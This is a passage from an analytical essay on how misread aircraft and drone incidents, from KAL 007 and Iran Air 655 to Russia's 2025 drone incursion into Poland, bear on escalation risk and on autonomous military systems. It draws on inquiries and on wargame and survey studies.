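The best clue to the aircraft's purpose was its lights. At 18:17 an air-defence officer raised the possibility that it was a passenger plane. According to ICAO, after some confusion about the lights, the command confirmed the order to destroy it, commenting, "If there are no lights it cannot be a passenger". A minute later Osipovich reported that the navigation lights and flashing beacon were on. By their own reasoning, the officers should then have reconsidered whether it was a passenger plane, but they repeated the order at 18:22.

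Soviet commanders were in a hurry because the aircraft was about to leave Soviet airspace, not because of any threat of attack. ICAO concluded that time had become the main concern in the command centres, which made no exhaustive effort to identify the aircraft even though some doubt remained. The Soviet Union would have lost a chance to punish an intruder by letting the aircraft go, but it did not risk losing a base, as it might have by waiting to shoot at an attacking aircraft.

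Osipovich flashed his lights and fired more than 200 cannon rounds as a warning. He later said that the rounds were armour-piercing and included no tracers, which glow in flight, so they would have been very hard to see. But Russia's defence ministry told ICAO that every fourth or fifth round was normally a tracer. Nobody called the airliner on 121.5 MHz, the civil emergency frequency. According to ICAO, Osipovich explained that retuning his radio would have cut him off from his controllers. Meanwhile the airliner began a routine climb from 33,000 to 35,000 feet, which Soviet commanders took for an attempt to escape. A missile hit it at 18:26:02, and everyone aboard died.

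### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had far better sensors than the Soviet defenders of Sakhalin. It carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that can track many aircraft at once and records what it detects. Rear Admiral William Fogarty used those records to reconstruct the seven-minute flight in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

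The radar data correctly showed an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas in Iran at 06:47 UTC, 87 kilometres from the ship, and climbing steadily inside a civil air corridor 37 kilometres wide. Throughout the flight, its transponder, a radio that answers radar with an identifying code, sent the ordinary air-traffic code 6760.

The crew of the USS Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi aircraft had hit another American warship, USS Stark, by mistake in May 1987, and under new rules issued afterwards, captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport which both airliners and military aircraft used. Intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. When Iran Air flight 655 took off, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew had standing orders to class every aircraft coming from Iran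 as "unknown assumed enemy".

An operator then picked up a military code, 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. He had pointed his identification equipment at the airport and not moved it to follow the airliner, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, carried unusually far by the weather. He announced an F-14, and nearly everyone in the control room accepted it, although one officer suggested the aircraft might be commercial. The ship's main system recorded only the code 6760.

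Captain Will Rogers learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire. At 06:51 the crew told their superiors that they would shoot at 37 kilometres unless the aircraft turned away. Rogers let it come closer because his crew had detected no fighter radar. At 06:54:05, with the aircraft about 17 kilometres away, he turned the firing key, and the missiles hit 38 seconds later.

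In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, Rogers heard that the aircraft was descending towards him. The large screens he was watching could not show altitude in real time. The petty officer who reported the descent had a display in front of him that showed the altitude rising. Rogers's senior air-defence adviser had the same figures on his own console but did not check them. The adviser later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he relied on colleagues he trusted. Medical experts advising the inquiry suggested that a person convinced of an attack may reject figures that do not fit that belief.

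A sailor checked the flight schedule but missed flight 655, which was listed for 09:50 local time and took off at 10:17. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the mistake to the delay, the darkness in the control room, and the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai.

The pilot was in contact with air traffic controllers at Bandar Abbas, so listening to them would probably have settled the question. But the ship had no way to hear them, according to the ICAO findings reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. Each American ship in the Gulf had a single civil-band radio, which was kept on the emergency frequency and could take an hour to retune.

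UPI (1988) reported that, by ICAO's count, the Americans sent the airliner seven warnings on a military frequency it had no equipment to receive and four on 121.5 MHz, which its crew was supposed to monitor. The pilots did not answer, perhaps because they were not listening or did not realise that the warnings were for them. The second explanation is plausible because the warnings gave a course and speed instead of a flight number. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June, a British Airways crew had followed an American warship's instruction to turn and nearly collided with another airliner.

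An Iranian P-3, a naval patrol aircraft, did answer a challenge that morning. Its crew said they were on a search mission and would stay away from the ship. The Americans still suspected that it was finding targets for the supposed fighter, so an answer from flight 655 might not have reassured them either.

The civil transponder code was even weaker evidence that the aircraft was civilian. Iranian military aircraft had used every type of code and sometimes followed civil routes, and the Navy's orders warned that a suicide attacker would probably behave normally until the last moment. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that an attacker could easily have used a civil code as camouflage. This was close to what signalling theory calls a pooling outcome, in which harmless and hostile actors send the same signal and observers cannot use it to tell them apart.

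Experience of challenging aircraft in the Gulf may also have led the crew to think airliners were much rarer than they were. From 2 June to 2 July, American ships there issued 150 challenges to aircraft, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet Oman's air traffic centre alone handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that any single mistake had changed the result, because Rogers would still have had to treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile until someone proved otherwise. "The proof never came," he wrote. Crowe had reason to protect the Navy, but his argument is plausible and, if anything, more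 worrying than Crist's, because it implies that the rules could have led to the same result even if everyone had read the screens correctly.

### The Norwegian research rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket, from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian early-warning radar detected it climbing steeply off the Norwegian coast, and at first its path resembled that of a missile launched from an American submarine. Russian officers had long worried that an attack might begin with one such missile, whose nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere would blind their radars before the main strike.

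A missile from those waters could have reached Moscow in just over ten minutes, so the warning crews had to pass on their report before they knew where the rocket was going. A few more minutes of tracking showed it was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch and harmed nobody.

Norway had told Russia and other governments about the launch weeks earlier through diplomatic channels, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. Relations between Russia and the West were fairly good at the time, and the notice would have given the crews an ordinary explanation for what they were seeing, though it would not have proved that the rocket was harmless.

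Accounts differ on how dangerous the alert was. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase is the communications set through which a Russian president can authorise a launch. Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, later ranked the alert among the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Russia came close to launching anything. Yeltsin also had a political reason to appear in command, because his war in Chechnya was going badly.

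The less alarming account seems more likely, because a single rocket gave Russia little reason to launch at once and no public evidence shows that its forces prepared to do so. Even on that account, a harmless rocket set off a warning that reached the president. Of the four incidents, only this one fits Posen's narrower meaning of inadvertent escalation, because it involved a nuclear state's early-warning radars.

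### The BrahMos missile

In March 2022 an Indian BrahMos supersonic cruise missile flew from Sirsa in northern India and came down in a thinly populated part of Mian Channu in Pakistan. Wallin and Reddie (2023) note in *Time to Act* that it caused no casualties but raised fears that Pakistan might respond in kind.

Pakistan's armed forces said their radar picked up the missile while it was still over India, before it turned towards the border. They said it flew at about 40,000 feet and travelled 124 kilometres into Pakistan, spending three to four minutes in Pakistani airspace. The radar could measure the missile's speed and direction but could not show what warhead it carried or why it had been launched. Pakistan later said the missile was unarmed.

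A phone call from India would have been the most useful clue to the missile's purpose. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not told it about the launch immediately. India publicly acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction. In August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. A 2005 agreement requires the two countries to warn each other before testing ballistic missiles, but it does not cover cruise missiles, and advance warning is impossible for an accidental launch.

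The public record does not show what Pakistani officers thought they were watching, so the episode is an example of unclear purpose rather than misread purpose. The lack of a military response does not prove that they chose restraint. They may have decided that one missile heading for farmland was probably a mistake, or the missile may have landed before anyone could decide. But Pakistan also held back in the following days, when its leaders had time to choose.

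### Why the identifying signals failed

In 1983, 1988 and 1995, someone had provided correct information about the aircraft or rocket. The failures had two different causes, which need different remedies.

Norway's launch notice never reached the people deciding how to respond, and neither, in effect, did flight 655's place in the schedule. Governments can fix much of this cheaply, for example by sending launch notices straight to radar crews and writing flight schedules in the ship's time zone. They can also make sure that warships and airliners can hear each other. ICAO amended its rules on intercepting civil aircraft after the 1983 disaster.

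Other information arrived but did not change the decision. The Soviet command heard about the airliner's lights, and the Vincennes received the transponder code, so better communications would not have helped in either case. More time might have, but the airliner approaching the Vincennes was covering about 12 kilometres a minute.

An identifying signal is also of little use without context. Japanese military radar received flight 007's transponder code while the aircraft was over Sakhalin, but Japan's representatives told ICAO that they had not realised it was a civil aircraft off its route.

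Early official accounts of both shootdowns contained errors. The Soviet government told Washington and Tokyo on 1 September 1983 that an unknown aircraft had flown without navigation lights, although the Soviet pilot had reported that the lights were on. In 1988 Crowe first announced that flight 655 had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's inquiry found the aircraft had been flying more slowly and climbing inside the corridor. A rival government deciding how to respond in the first hours would therefore have heard a false account from the side that fired, even if that side believed it.

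### The objection that wars rarely begin by accident

None of these incidents led to a war, which is the best reason to doubt that misread aircraft are a major cause of war. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study of uncrewed systems in the Pacific, accepts that few major wars have begun through accidental escalation, despite close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis. The MIT essay on inadvertent war made much the same point.

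Four peaceful outcomes are too few to show that the risk of war was low. If each incident had a 5 per cent chance of starting a war, there would still be an 81 per cent chance that all four would end without one. The wider historical record is stronger evidence. Armed forces have misidentified aircraft many times and few wars have followed, so the risk from any one incident is probably low.

But a low risk adds up if incidents become common. If each incident had a 1 per cent chance of causing a war, fifty independent incidents would carry a combined risk of about 40 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and the real risk would vary greatly with the politics of each crisis.

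The circumstances of the four cases also favoured restraint. Soviet airspace was no longer at issue after flight 007 crashed, and neither South Korea nor the United States needed to strike quickly to protect its forces. Iran was worn down by eight years of war with Iraq and much weaker than the United States at sea. It took its complaint to ICAO and accepted a ceasefire with Iraq later that month. Pakistan had suffered no deaths and could demand an explanation.

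CNAS argues that a clash between the United States and China could be harder to contain, partly because the two governments would probably disagree about whose air or sea space it happened in. When CNAS wrote, they were also not using military communication links like those that had helped Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. Most important, a navy that fires its missiles first may gain a decisive advantage, so each side could fear waiting. These arguments rest on geography and military planning, and no recent war between major navies has tested them. But the conditions they identify were missing in 1983, 1988 and 2022, so those outcomes offer limited reassurance.

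The objection is also about war, but governments have reason to care about smaller disasters. The two shootdowns killed 559 people. The second grew out of a skirmish that had begun less than an hour earlier, when Iranian boats fired near an American helicopter.

### What the cases can show about autonomous systems

No defender in these cases faced an autonomous military system, so the incidents cannot show that autonomy makes misidentification more common. They are also famous because something went wrong. Many encounters end without a shootdown, as did the 150 challenges in the Gulf during the month before flight 655.

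The cases show that observers can read intentions into automatic behaviour. Flight 007's autopilot held a compass heading for hours, and the crew then made a scheduled climb. Soviet commanders saw an intruder on a steady course and interpreted the climb as an attempt to escape. An autonomous aircraft following its program could cause the same confusion. For example, the Reaper described in the first section turns by itself when its data link fails.

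The cases only partly support the idea that a crew makes an aircraft safer to approach. Both airliners had pilots who could have answered a radio call, but one crew received no call and the other did not respond to the four it might have heard. The crew of the Iranian P-3 answered but remained under suspicion. Removing the crew eliminates a safeguard that can work but failed in both shootdowns.

Neither airliner case can show whether the greater readiness to fire on uncrewed aircraft matters more than the owner's weaker reason to retaliate when one is shot down. The drone misidentifications of 2024 are more direct evidence of how readily forces fire on uncrewed aircraft.

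Automating the defender's side could help or harm. Wallin and Reddie warn that artificial intelligence in targeting and early warning might make close calls more common, and they recommend shared standards for testing it. On the Vincennes, Aegis correctly showed flight 655 climbing while several people believed it was descending, so software that compared their spoken reports with the radar record could have exposed the error. But software that applied the ship's standing orders would have begun by classing the flight as an assumed enemy. It could have measured the climb correctly and still recommended firing, because the orders treated normal behaviour as a possible disguise.

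## Iran's 2019 shootdown of an American drone, and wargames on drone losses

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an RQ-4A Global Hawk, an unarmed American surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. Unlike the officers who fired on airliners in 1983 and 1988, the Iranians seem to have known what they were shooting at. They called it a spy drone, and the United States said it was on a surveillance mission. The episode is therefore of little use for studying misread purposes, but it is good evidence of how a powerful country reacts to losing an expensive drone.

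### The shootdown

The US Navy drone was watching the Gulf of Oman after the previous week's attacks on oil tankers, which Washington blamed on Iran. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Iran Shoots Down U.S. Global Hawk Operating in International Airspace*, an Iranian missile hit the drone at high altitude about 34 kilometres from the nearest point on Iran's coast. A country's airspace normally ends 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) out to sea, so by this account the drone was well outside Iranian airspace.

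The United Nations' *Letter dated 20 June 2019 from the Permanent Representative* (2019) gives Iran's version. It says the drone took off at 00:14 local time, switched off its identification equipment and flew through the strait to the port of Chabahar in "a clear spying operation". According to the letter, the drone entered Iranian airspace on the way back despite repeated radio warnings, and Iran fired at 04:05, citing its right of self-defence. Iran's foreign minister published a map of the flight, which the American secretary of state dismissed as hand-drawn and not credible. Iran also displayed debris that it said came from its own waters.

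The Americans may have been less certain than they sounded. A senior official told the New York Times that some in the government worried that the drone or another American aircraft had crossed into Iranian airspace (quoted in Horton, *White House*, 2019). So the main factual dispute was about where the aircraft was, and knowing more about its purpose would not have settled that.

Iran's commanders said they had spared a crewed aircraft. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, head of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said an American P-8 patrol jet with 35 people aboard had also entered Iranian airspace. *Iran Chose To Take Out Drone Instead of Manned Navy Jet* (2019) reported his claim that Iran shot down the drone instead to avoid the possibility of all-out war. Janes, a defence publisher, quoted him as saying that the aim was to warn American forces.

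*Iran said it could have shot down a US plane* (Browne and Bozorgmehr, 2019) reports that a US official confirmed a P-8 was in the area but said it was in international airspace. The Navy normally puts nine people on a P-8, not 35. Hajizadeh also had an obvious interest in making his forces look capable and merciful. Still, if he described the decision honestly, Iran expected the United States to tolerate the loss of a drone.

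### The strikes that Trump called off

That expectation nearly proved wrong. President Donald Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then called them off. He said he did this ten minutes before the attack, after a general told him about 150 people would die. Trump did not think this was proportionate to shooting down an uncrewed aircraft. The United States Institute of Peace collected that week's public statements, which conflict on how close the attack came. A senior official said planes were already in the air, while Trump said they were not.

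If the strikes had gone ahead, the shootdown would have been a clear case of inadvertent escalation in RAND's sense, since Iran does not seem to have expected an attack on its own soil. It had some reason to expect restraint. On 6 June Iranian-backed Houthi forces in Yemen shot down an American MQ-9 Reaper, and on 13 June Iran fired a missile at another and missed. The United States announced no military response to either incident.

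The lack of a crew mattered to Trump, who said on the day of the shootdown that a person aboard would have made "a big, big difference". But he had also campaigned on ending long wars, and the official who spoke to the Times said that doubts about the drone's position had influenced him too. Nobody can tell whether the lack of a crew alone would have been enough to make him hold back.

Doubt about who had given the orders may also have helped calm the crisis. Trump suggested that "a general or somebody" had fired by mistake, and Vice President Mike Pence said he was not convinced that Iran's top leaders had authorised the shot. Two days after the shootdown, Hajizadeh made a similar allowance for the Americans, according to USIP, saying that a general or some operators might have been responsible for the intrusion. Neither theory was well supported, and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards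 had already called the shootdown a clear message. But a leader can back down more easily if he can blame a rival's subordinate, so uncertainty about intent can calm a crisis as well as worsen it.

The United States imposed more sanctions and carried out a cyberattack. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, considers the cyberattack a restrained response to the shootdown. But the New York Times report he cites was headlined "U.S. Cyberattack Hurt Iran's Ability to Target Oil Tankers", so the cyberattack was probably at least partly a response to the tanker attacks.

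The following month Trump said that an American warship had destroyed an Iranian drone. Vahdat and Rising (2019) reported in *Trump Says U.S. Destroyed Iranian Drone. Iran Says It Didn't Happen* that Iran denied the loss. A government that denies a loss has no need to retaliate for it, and Iran could hardly have denied losing an aircraft whose crew had been killed or captured.

### Losses in 2015 and 2023

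Russia also denied losing a drone in October 2015, after Turkey shot down one that had strayed across its border from Syria. Russia took no visible action in response. The next month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. According to Lin-Greenberg's doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, imposed sanctions and moved to stop Russian tourists from visiting Turkey.

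Russia and Turkey reacted very differently to the two incidents, which were only weeks apart, and this makes them an unusually good natural comparison. But this is only one pair of incidents, and they differed in more than whether the aircraft had a crew. The jet was worth far more than the drone, Russia never admitted owning the drone, and the jet was the second Russian loss in a row. Even after losing the jet, Russia did not attack Turkey itself.

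On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 drone over international waters in the Black Sea. The US military said the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and one of them hit its propeller, forcing the remote crew to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control after a sharp manoeuvre. It also said the drone had been flying towards the Russian border with its transponder off, inside a zone Russia had closed because of its war in Ukraine. The United States released the drone's video, protested and soon resumed its flights. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day.

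The Black Sea collision fits the idea that owners tolerate drone losses, but both governments also had strong reasons to avoid fighting another nuclear power. Crewed encounters between nuclear powers have ended peacefully too. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. China held the 24 American crew members for more than a week, but diplomats settled the matter.

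During the Cold War, the United States usually responded to the loss of crewed reconnaissance aircraft with protests. By Lin-Greenberg's count, communist states shot down at least seven between 1950 and 1960, killing 76 Americans. In 1969 North Korea shot down another, killing 31 people, and President Richard Nixon ordered a large mobilisation but no strike. The United States generally refused to acknowledge drone losses, even after rivals displayed the wreckage. The absence of a crew does seem to have reduced tensions, but war was already unlikely even when a crewed aircraft was lost.

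### Seven teams and one lost aircraft

Real incidents differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of having a crew on board, so Lin-Greenberg (2022, *Wargame of Drones*) tested it in an experiment. He randomly assigned 28 participants with military experience, half of whom had worked in air defence or drone operations, to seven teams. Each team played a US planning cell at a regional air operations centre and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander. Note-takers recorded the discussions and interviewed the teams afterwards. The sessions took place at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017 (Lin-Greenberg 2019, *Game of Drones*).

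In the scenario, the invented state of Dakastan, an American ally, was disputing a resource-rich border region with its invented neighbour, Katunia. Katunian forces used a surface-to-air missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12 Liberty, a small propeller aircraft, and that all four of its crew were dead. The briefings were otherwise identical.

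None of the four drone teams recommended a retaliatory strike. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one army officer said. One team proposed a public condemnation and moved later flights away from the border. Another threatened sanctions, planned fighter escorts and warned that it would use force after any further attack. A third combined a diplomatic protest with a higher alert level and another reconnaissance flight. The fourth chose a show of force near the disputed area.

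All three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes. One would hit a single missile launcher from inside friendly airspace, and another would hit aircraft hangars, hoping to avoid casualties. The third would attack any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. Two of the three sent troops into Katunia for the remains. Only one of the teams that had lost a drone considered a mission to recover or destroy the wreckage, and only if it was easy.

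Lin-Greenberg expected this difference because a drone loss should give planners less practical reason to weaken the enemy's forces and should make them less angry. The discussions supported both explanations, although players spent more time on practical arguments. Players joked about the drone, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. After the loss of the MC-12, by contrast, an army colonel announced that "the gloves are off". But the drone teams did not think they could ignore the attack. Three of the four worried that a weak response would damage America's reputation or invite an attack on a crewed aircraft.

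The difference is decent evidence that the type of aircraft affected these players. If it had no effect, the same three teams would have recommended strikes either way. There are 35 ways to choose three teams out of seven, so random assignment had only a 1 in 35 chance of putting exactly those three in the crewed group.

The games are much weaker evidence of how often drone losses lead to strikes. If each drone team had a 30 per cent chance of recommending a strike, all four would still hold back about a quarter of the time. According to Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, one of the four teams first agreed to destroy the missile site, then settled for the show of force because it feared escalation.

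The games may also exaggerate the contrast. All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft chose strikes, although American presidents during the Cold War usually did not. No team that lost a drone chose strikes, but Trump approved them in 2019. The drone in the games was also an old Predator worth about $4 million, and one player joked that Katunia was helping the Air Force to retire it. The Global Hawk that Iran shot down cost about $130 million.

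### What officers said in the survey

To compensate for the small number of games, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar scenario. The survey varied whether the lost aircraft had a pilot and whether that pilot died, was captured or was rescued. Officers chose one of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. This suggests that officers care about danger to a crew as well as deaths.

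The dissertation gives fuller figures for a sample of 78 officers. In their scenario, the lost aircraft was either a Global Hawk drone or a crewed U-2 spy plane, and the attacker was a strong regional power.

| What was lost | Officers | Chose a show of force | Chose an airstrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 19 | 16% | 21% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 19 | 21% | 32% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 19 | 42% | 26% |
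| Crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 21 | 24% | 57% |

Far more officers supported airstrikes after the death of a pilot than after the loss of a drone. The capture of a pilot made little difference, with five officers supporting airstrikes compared with four for a drone. About a fifth of the officers wanted to bomb the missile site over the loss of a Global Hawk, which is close to what Trump approved in 2019. A survey of 1,609 members of the American public found the same pattern with less support overall, as about 8 per cent chose an airstrike after the loss of a drone and 27 per cent after the death of a pilot.

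Lin-Greenberg acknowledges several limits to his evidence. Wargames can show that a decision is plausible but cannot predict what leaders will decide. Low stakes and short deadlines may make players bolder than they would be in a real crisis. Nobody played Katunia, so no team faced a response to its plan. The players were Americans with military experience, and elected leaders might give more weight to public opinion. He also expects restraint to weaken if attacks on drones continue, especially for a state with few drones.

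Drones might look safe only because governments send them on missions where little is at stake. Lin-Greenberg answers this objection by pointing out that China flies drones over contested waters and the United States has sent them to the Baltic region. The reply is reasonable, but it does not rule out that governments tend to keep drones away from the most dangerous places.

### When the drone belongs to the other side

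The main wargame measured how a drone's owner reacts to losing it. The players knew that the drone was American, unarmed and had been flying in friendly airspace, so they had no reason to wonder about its purpose. The result therefore cannot show how an air-defence crew would respond to an approaching drone whose purpose it did not know.

A second game comes closer. The 2022 article mentions it only briefly, but the dissertation describes it in full. The same teams had to defend an airbase in Dakastan against a Katunian attack aircraft that was 30 minutes away and not answering radio calls. Three teams faced a piloted Su-25 jet, and four faced a CH-4 drone.

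The teams facing the jet looked for innocent explanations, such as that the pilot was defecting, was lost or had a broken radio. All three sent fighters to intercept it, and two planned warning shots if it did not comply. The teams facing the drone were quicker to assume an attack, and they often skipped steps that would have given it a chance to leave. Part of this had a practical reason, since a drone has no pilot aboard to see a warning shot. But one team placed its missile batteries on alert, planned to shoot if the drone neared a base or a town, and joked about a "turkey shoot".

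Lin-Greenberg then asked 78 officers about an aircraft approaching a coalition base in the Middle East. It had come near the base five times in the past week and was not answering radio calls. Of the 39 officers who read that it was an Iranian-made Shahed 129 drone, 51 per cent would go as far as shooting it down, compared with 10 per cent of the 39 who read that it was a crewed Su-25. Among 303 members of the public, the figures were 36 and 9 per cent.

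When explaining their choice, 59 per cent of the officers facing the drone mentioned hostile intent or the need to defend the base, compared with 36 per cent of those facing the jet. The earlier calculations assumed that removing the crew makes a mistaken shot less serious but doesn't change the estimated chance of attack. These answers suggest that it may also raise that estimate, perhaps because officers have less sympathy for a silent drone than for a silent pilot, who could be in trouble. If so, the calculations understate how readily defenders will fire on drones.

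NATO's responses to recent Russian incursions show a similar contrast. Dizikes (2025), in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, notes that NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory. When three Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO intercepted them but did not fire.

Defenders can also go well beyond shooting down the drone, the strongest response the survey listed. Woodhams and Borrie report that Israel bombed Syrian forces in July 2018 after a Syrian drone entered its airspace. Israel had similarly struck Iranian targets in Syria that February. In these cases the drone's owner lost more than the drone, and the defender had the greater reason to show restraint.

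### More shots but milder replies

In his book *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drone operations are less likely to grow into wider conflicts than similar operations with crewed aircraft. He accepts that drones also encourage states to use force more often. Whether drones make a crisis safer overall depends on which effect is larger.

His figures allow a rough check. Among the officers, 51 per cent would shoot down an intruding drone, and 21 per cent would respond to the loss of their own drone with an airstrike. If these percentages were the probabilities for the two sides in an encounter, about 11 per cent of encounters with drones would lead to an airstrike. For crewed aircraft, 10 per cent would shoot one down and 57 per cent would respond with an airstrike if their own pilot died, which gives about 6 per cent. The public's answers give nearly the same result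 for both, about 3 per cent for drones and 2.5 per cent for crewed aircraft.

So the officers' greater readiness to shoot at drones more than cancels out their milder response to losing one. This calculation is fragile because the two surveys described different aircraft in different places, some groups had only about 20 people, and Americans answered for both sides. The scale also stopped at a limited airstrike, so it could not record the larger war that a dead crew might provoke, which makes crewed aircraft look safer than they are. But the calculation does show why mild reactions to drone losses don't prove that drones calm crises. If states also fly drones more often, there will be more encounters that can go wrong.

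Lin-Greenberg's position is still stronger than the view that cheap weapons must lead to more war. Most drone losses have ended without serious retaliation, and he has experimental evidence for one of the reasons. But the evidence better supports claims about what happens after a single loss than about a crisis in which both sides fly drones every day.

### The missing experiment

The intruder game and survey compared a drone with a crewed aircraft, but both were known to be attack aircraft, so participants never had to decide whether they were looking at a scout, a supply drone or a bomber. The drone was also remotely piloted, so the results cannot show whether autonomy would make defenders more or less willing to fire. An earlier survey by Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald (2017), *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, had the same gap. It asked experts and the public about shooting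 down another country's aircraft, and varied only whether the aircraft had a crew.

No experiment from 2023 to 2026 appears to have varied an approaching system's apparent purpose or its autonomy. The closest experiments tested other uses of automation. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of parliament and members of the public about Russian nuclear threats during an imagined invasion of Estonia. They found some, but inconsistent, evidence that threats seem more credible or work better when a machine would carry them out. The public, but not the politicians, thought that automation made accidental nuclear use more likely. People who believe this might also see an autonomous drone's intrusion as a malfunction, but the study did not test this.

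*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public to see how much each group relied on advice from an AI system. This reliance matters for defenders who use software to identify aircraft, but the AI in the experiment was helping people make a decision, whereas an air-defence crew would be trying to work out what someone else's machine was doing.

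A simple experiment could test whether people shoot at drones because they expect an attack or because they think a mistake would have minor consequences. Researchers could show air-defence officers the same radar track and camera image, and randomly describe the aircraft as a surveillance, cargo or attack drone, or leave out its purpose. They could separately vary whether a remote crew or onboard software was flying it. The officers would estimate the chance of an attack and then decide whether to fire, which would help separate the two explanations. A marker that showed a harmless purpose would help mainly if officers fire because they expect an attack.

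## The drones that entered Poland in September 2025

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, more than 30 Russian drones flew into Poland. NATO pilots shot down a few of them. This was the first time since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 that the alliance had fired on Russian aircraft over its own territory. The pilots and their commanders had to choose targets without knowing what any drone carried, a situation that Lin-Greenberg's experiments did not include.

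### Seven hours over Poland

The first drone crossed the border at about 23:30 and the last at about 06:30, according to *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026), an account of the prosecutors' closed investigation in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Poland first announced 19 violations of its airspace and later 21. In November Lieutenant General Maciej Klisz put the number at 23. The prosecutors counted more than 30 drones at 27 places, some about 300 kilometres from the border with Belarus. In March 2026 another drone, probably from the same night, was found at a mine 170 kilometres west of Warsaw, Reuters reported. The rising count suggests that radar missed some drones, although Klisz noted that several broke apart, which makes it hard to count drones from their wreckage.

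Polish F-16 and Dutch F-35 fighters took off to intercept the drones, supported by an Italian early-warning aircraft and a tanker. The fighters shot down up to four drones according to Newsday (2025), and at least three according to *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025). Poland closed the airspace over Chopin and Modlin airports near Warsaw and over Lublin and Rzeszów airports in the east.

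Nobody was hurt. The worst known damage was to a house in the eastern village of Wyryki-Wola. Early reports blamed a falling drone, and later ones blamed a missile from a Polish F-16. hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026) reports that prosecutors concluded a year later that an AIM-9X Sidewinder missile from an F-35 had hit the roof and exploded. Rzeczpospolita adds that the pilot was Dutch, and that other missiles missed their targets and landed on farmland and in a forest.

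Poland invoked Article 4 of the NATO treaty, under which a member that feels threatened can request consultations with its allies. It did not invoke Article 5, the promise of collective defence. On 12 September NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation that brought more fighter jets and air defences to the alliance's eastern border. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Poland was closer to open conflict than at any time since the Second World War, but that he saw no reason to believe it was on the brink of war.

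### A decoy built to look dangerous

Many of the drones were Gerberas, small propeller aircraft made mostly of foam. The Gerbera looks like the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed strike drone that Russia builds under the name Geran-2. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Moscow Downplays Drone Incursion on Poland* (2025) puts the price of a Gerbera at $3,000 to $5,000. *Russia Tests NATO With Poland Drone Breach* (Fix and Dumbacher, 2025) estimates $35,000 for each drone that night, but that figure probably fits the larger Shahed better.

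Russia mainly uses the Gerbera as a decoy, sending it among armed Shaheds so that Ukrainian defenders waste ammunition on it. Gerberas often make up half the drones in a large attack. The airframe can also carry a camera or up to five kilograms of explosive, according to UNITED24 Media. In September 2026, Moldova for the first time found a Gerbera carrying a camera on its territory.

The earlier discussion of signalling assumed that the owner of a harmless drone wants defenders to recognise it as harmless. The owner of a decoy wants defenders to mistake it for a weapon, because a decoy they can identify is worthless. A marker for harmless drones could not help here, because Russia would never put one on a Gerbera decoy and would put one on an armed Shahed only to deceive.

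### What was visible in flight and in the wreckage

Radar tracked the drones unreliably because small foam or plastic aircraft reflect radar waves poorly, and it could not show whether a Gerbera was carrying explosives. Even Ukrainian crews, who face Gerberas and Shaheds almost every night, cannot easily tell one type from the other. According to Euromaidan Press' *Poland revises drone threat assessment* (2025), Klisz said that several hundred drones were heading from Ukraine towards Poland that night, and that his command treats every object flying west as a potential threat.

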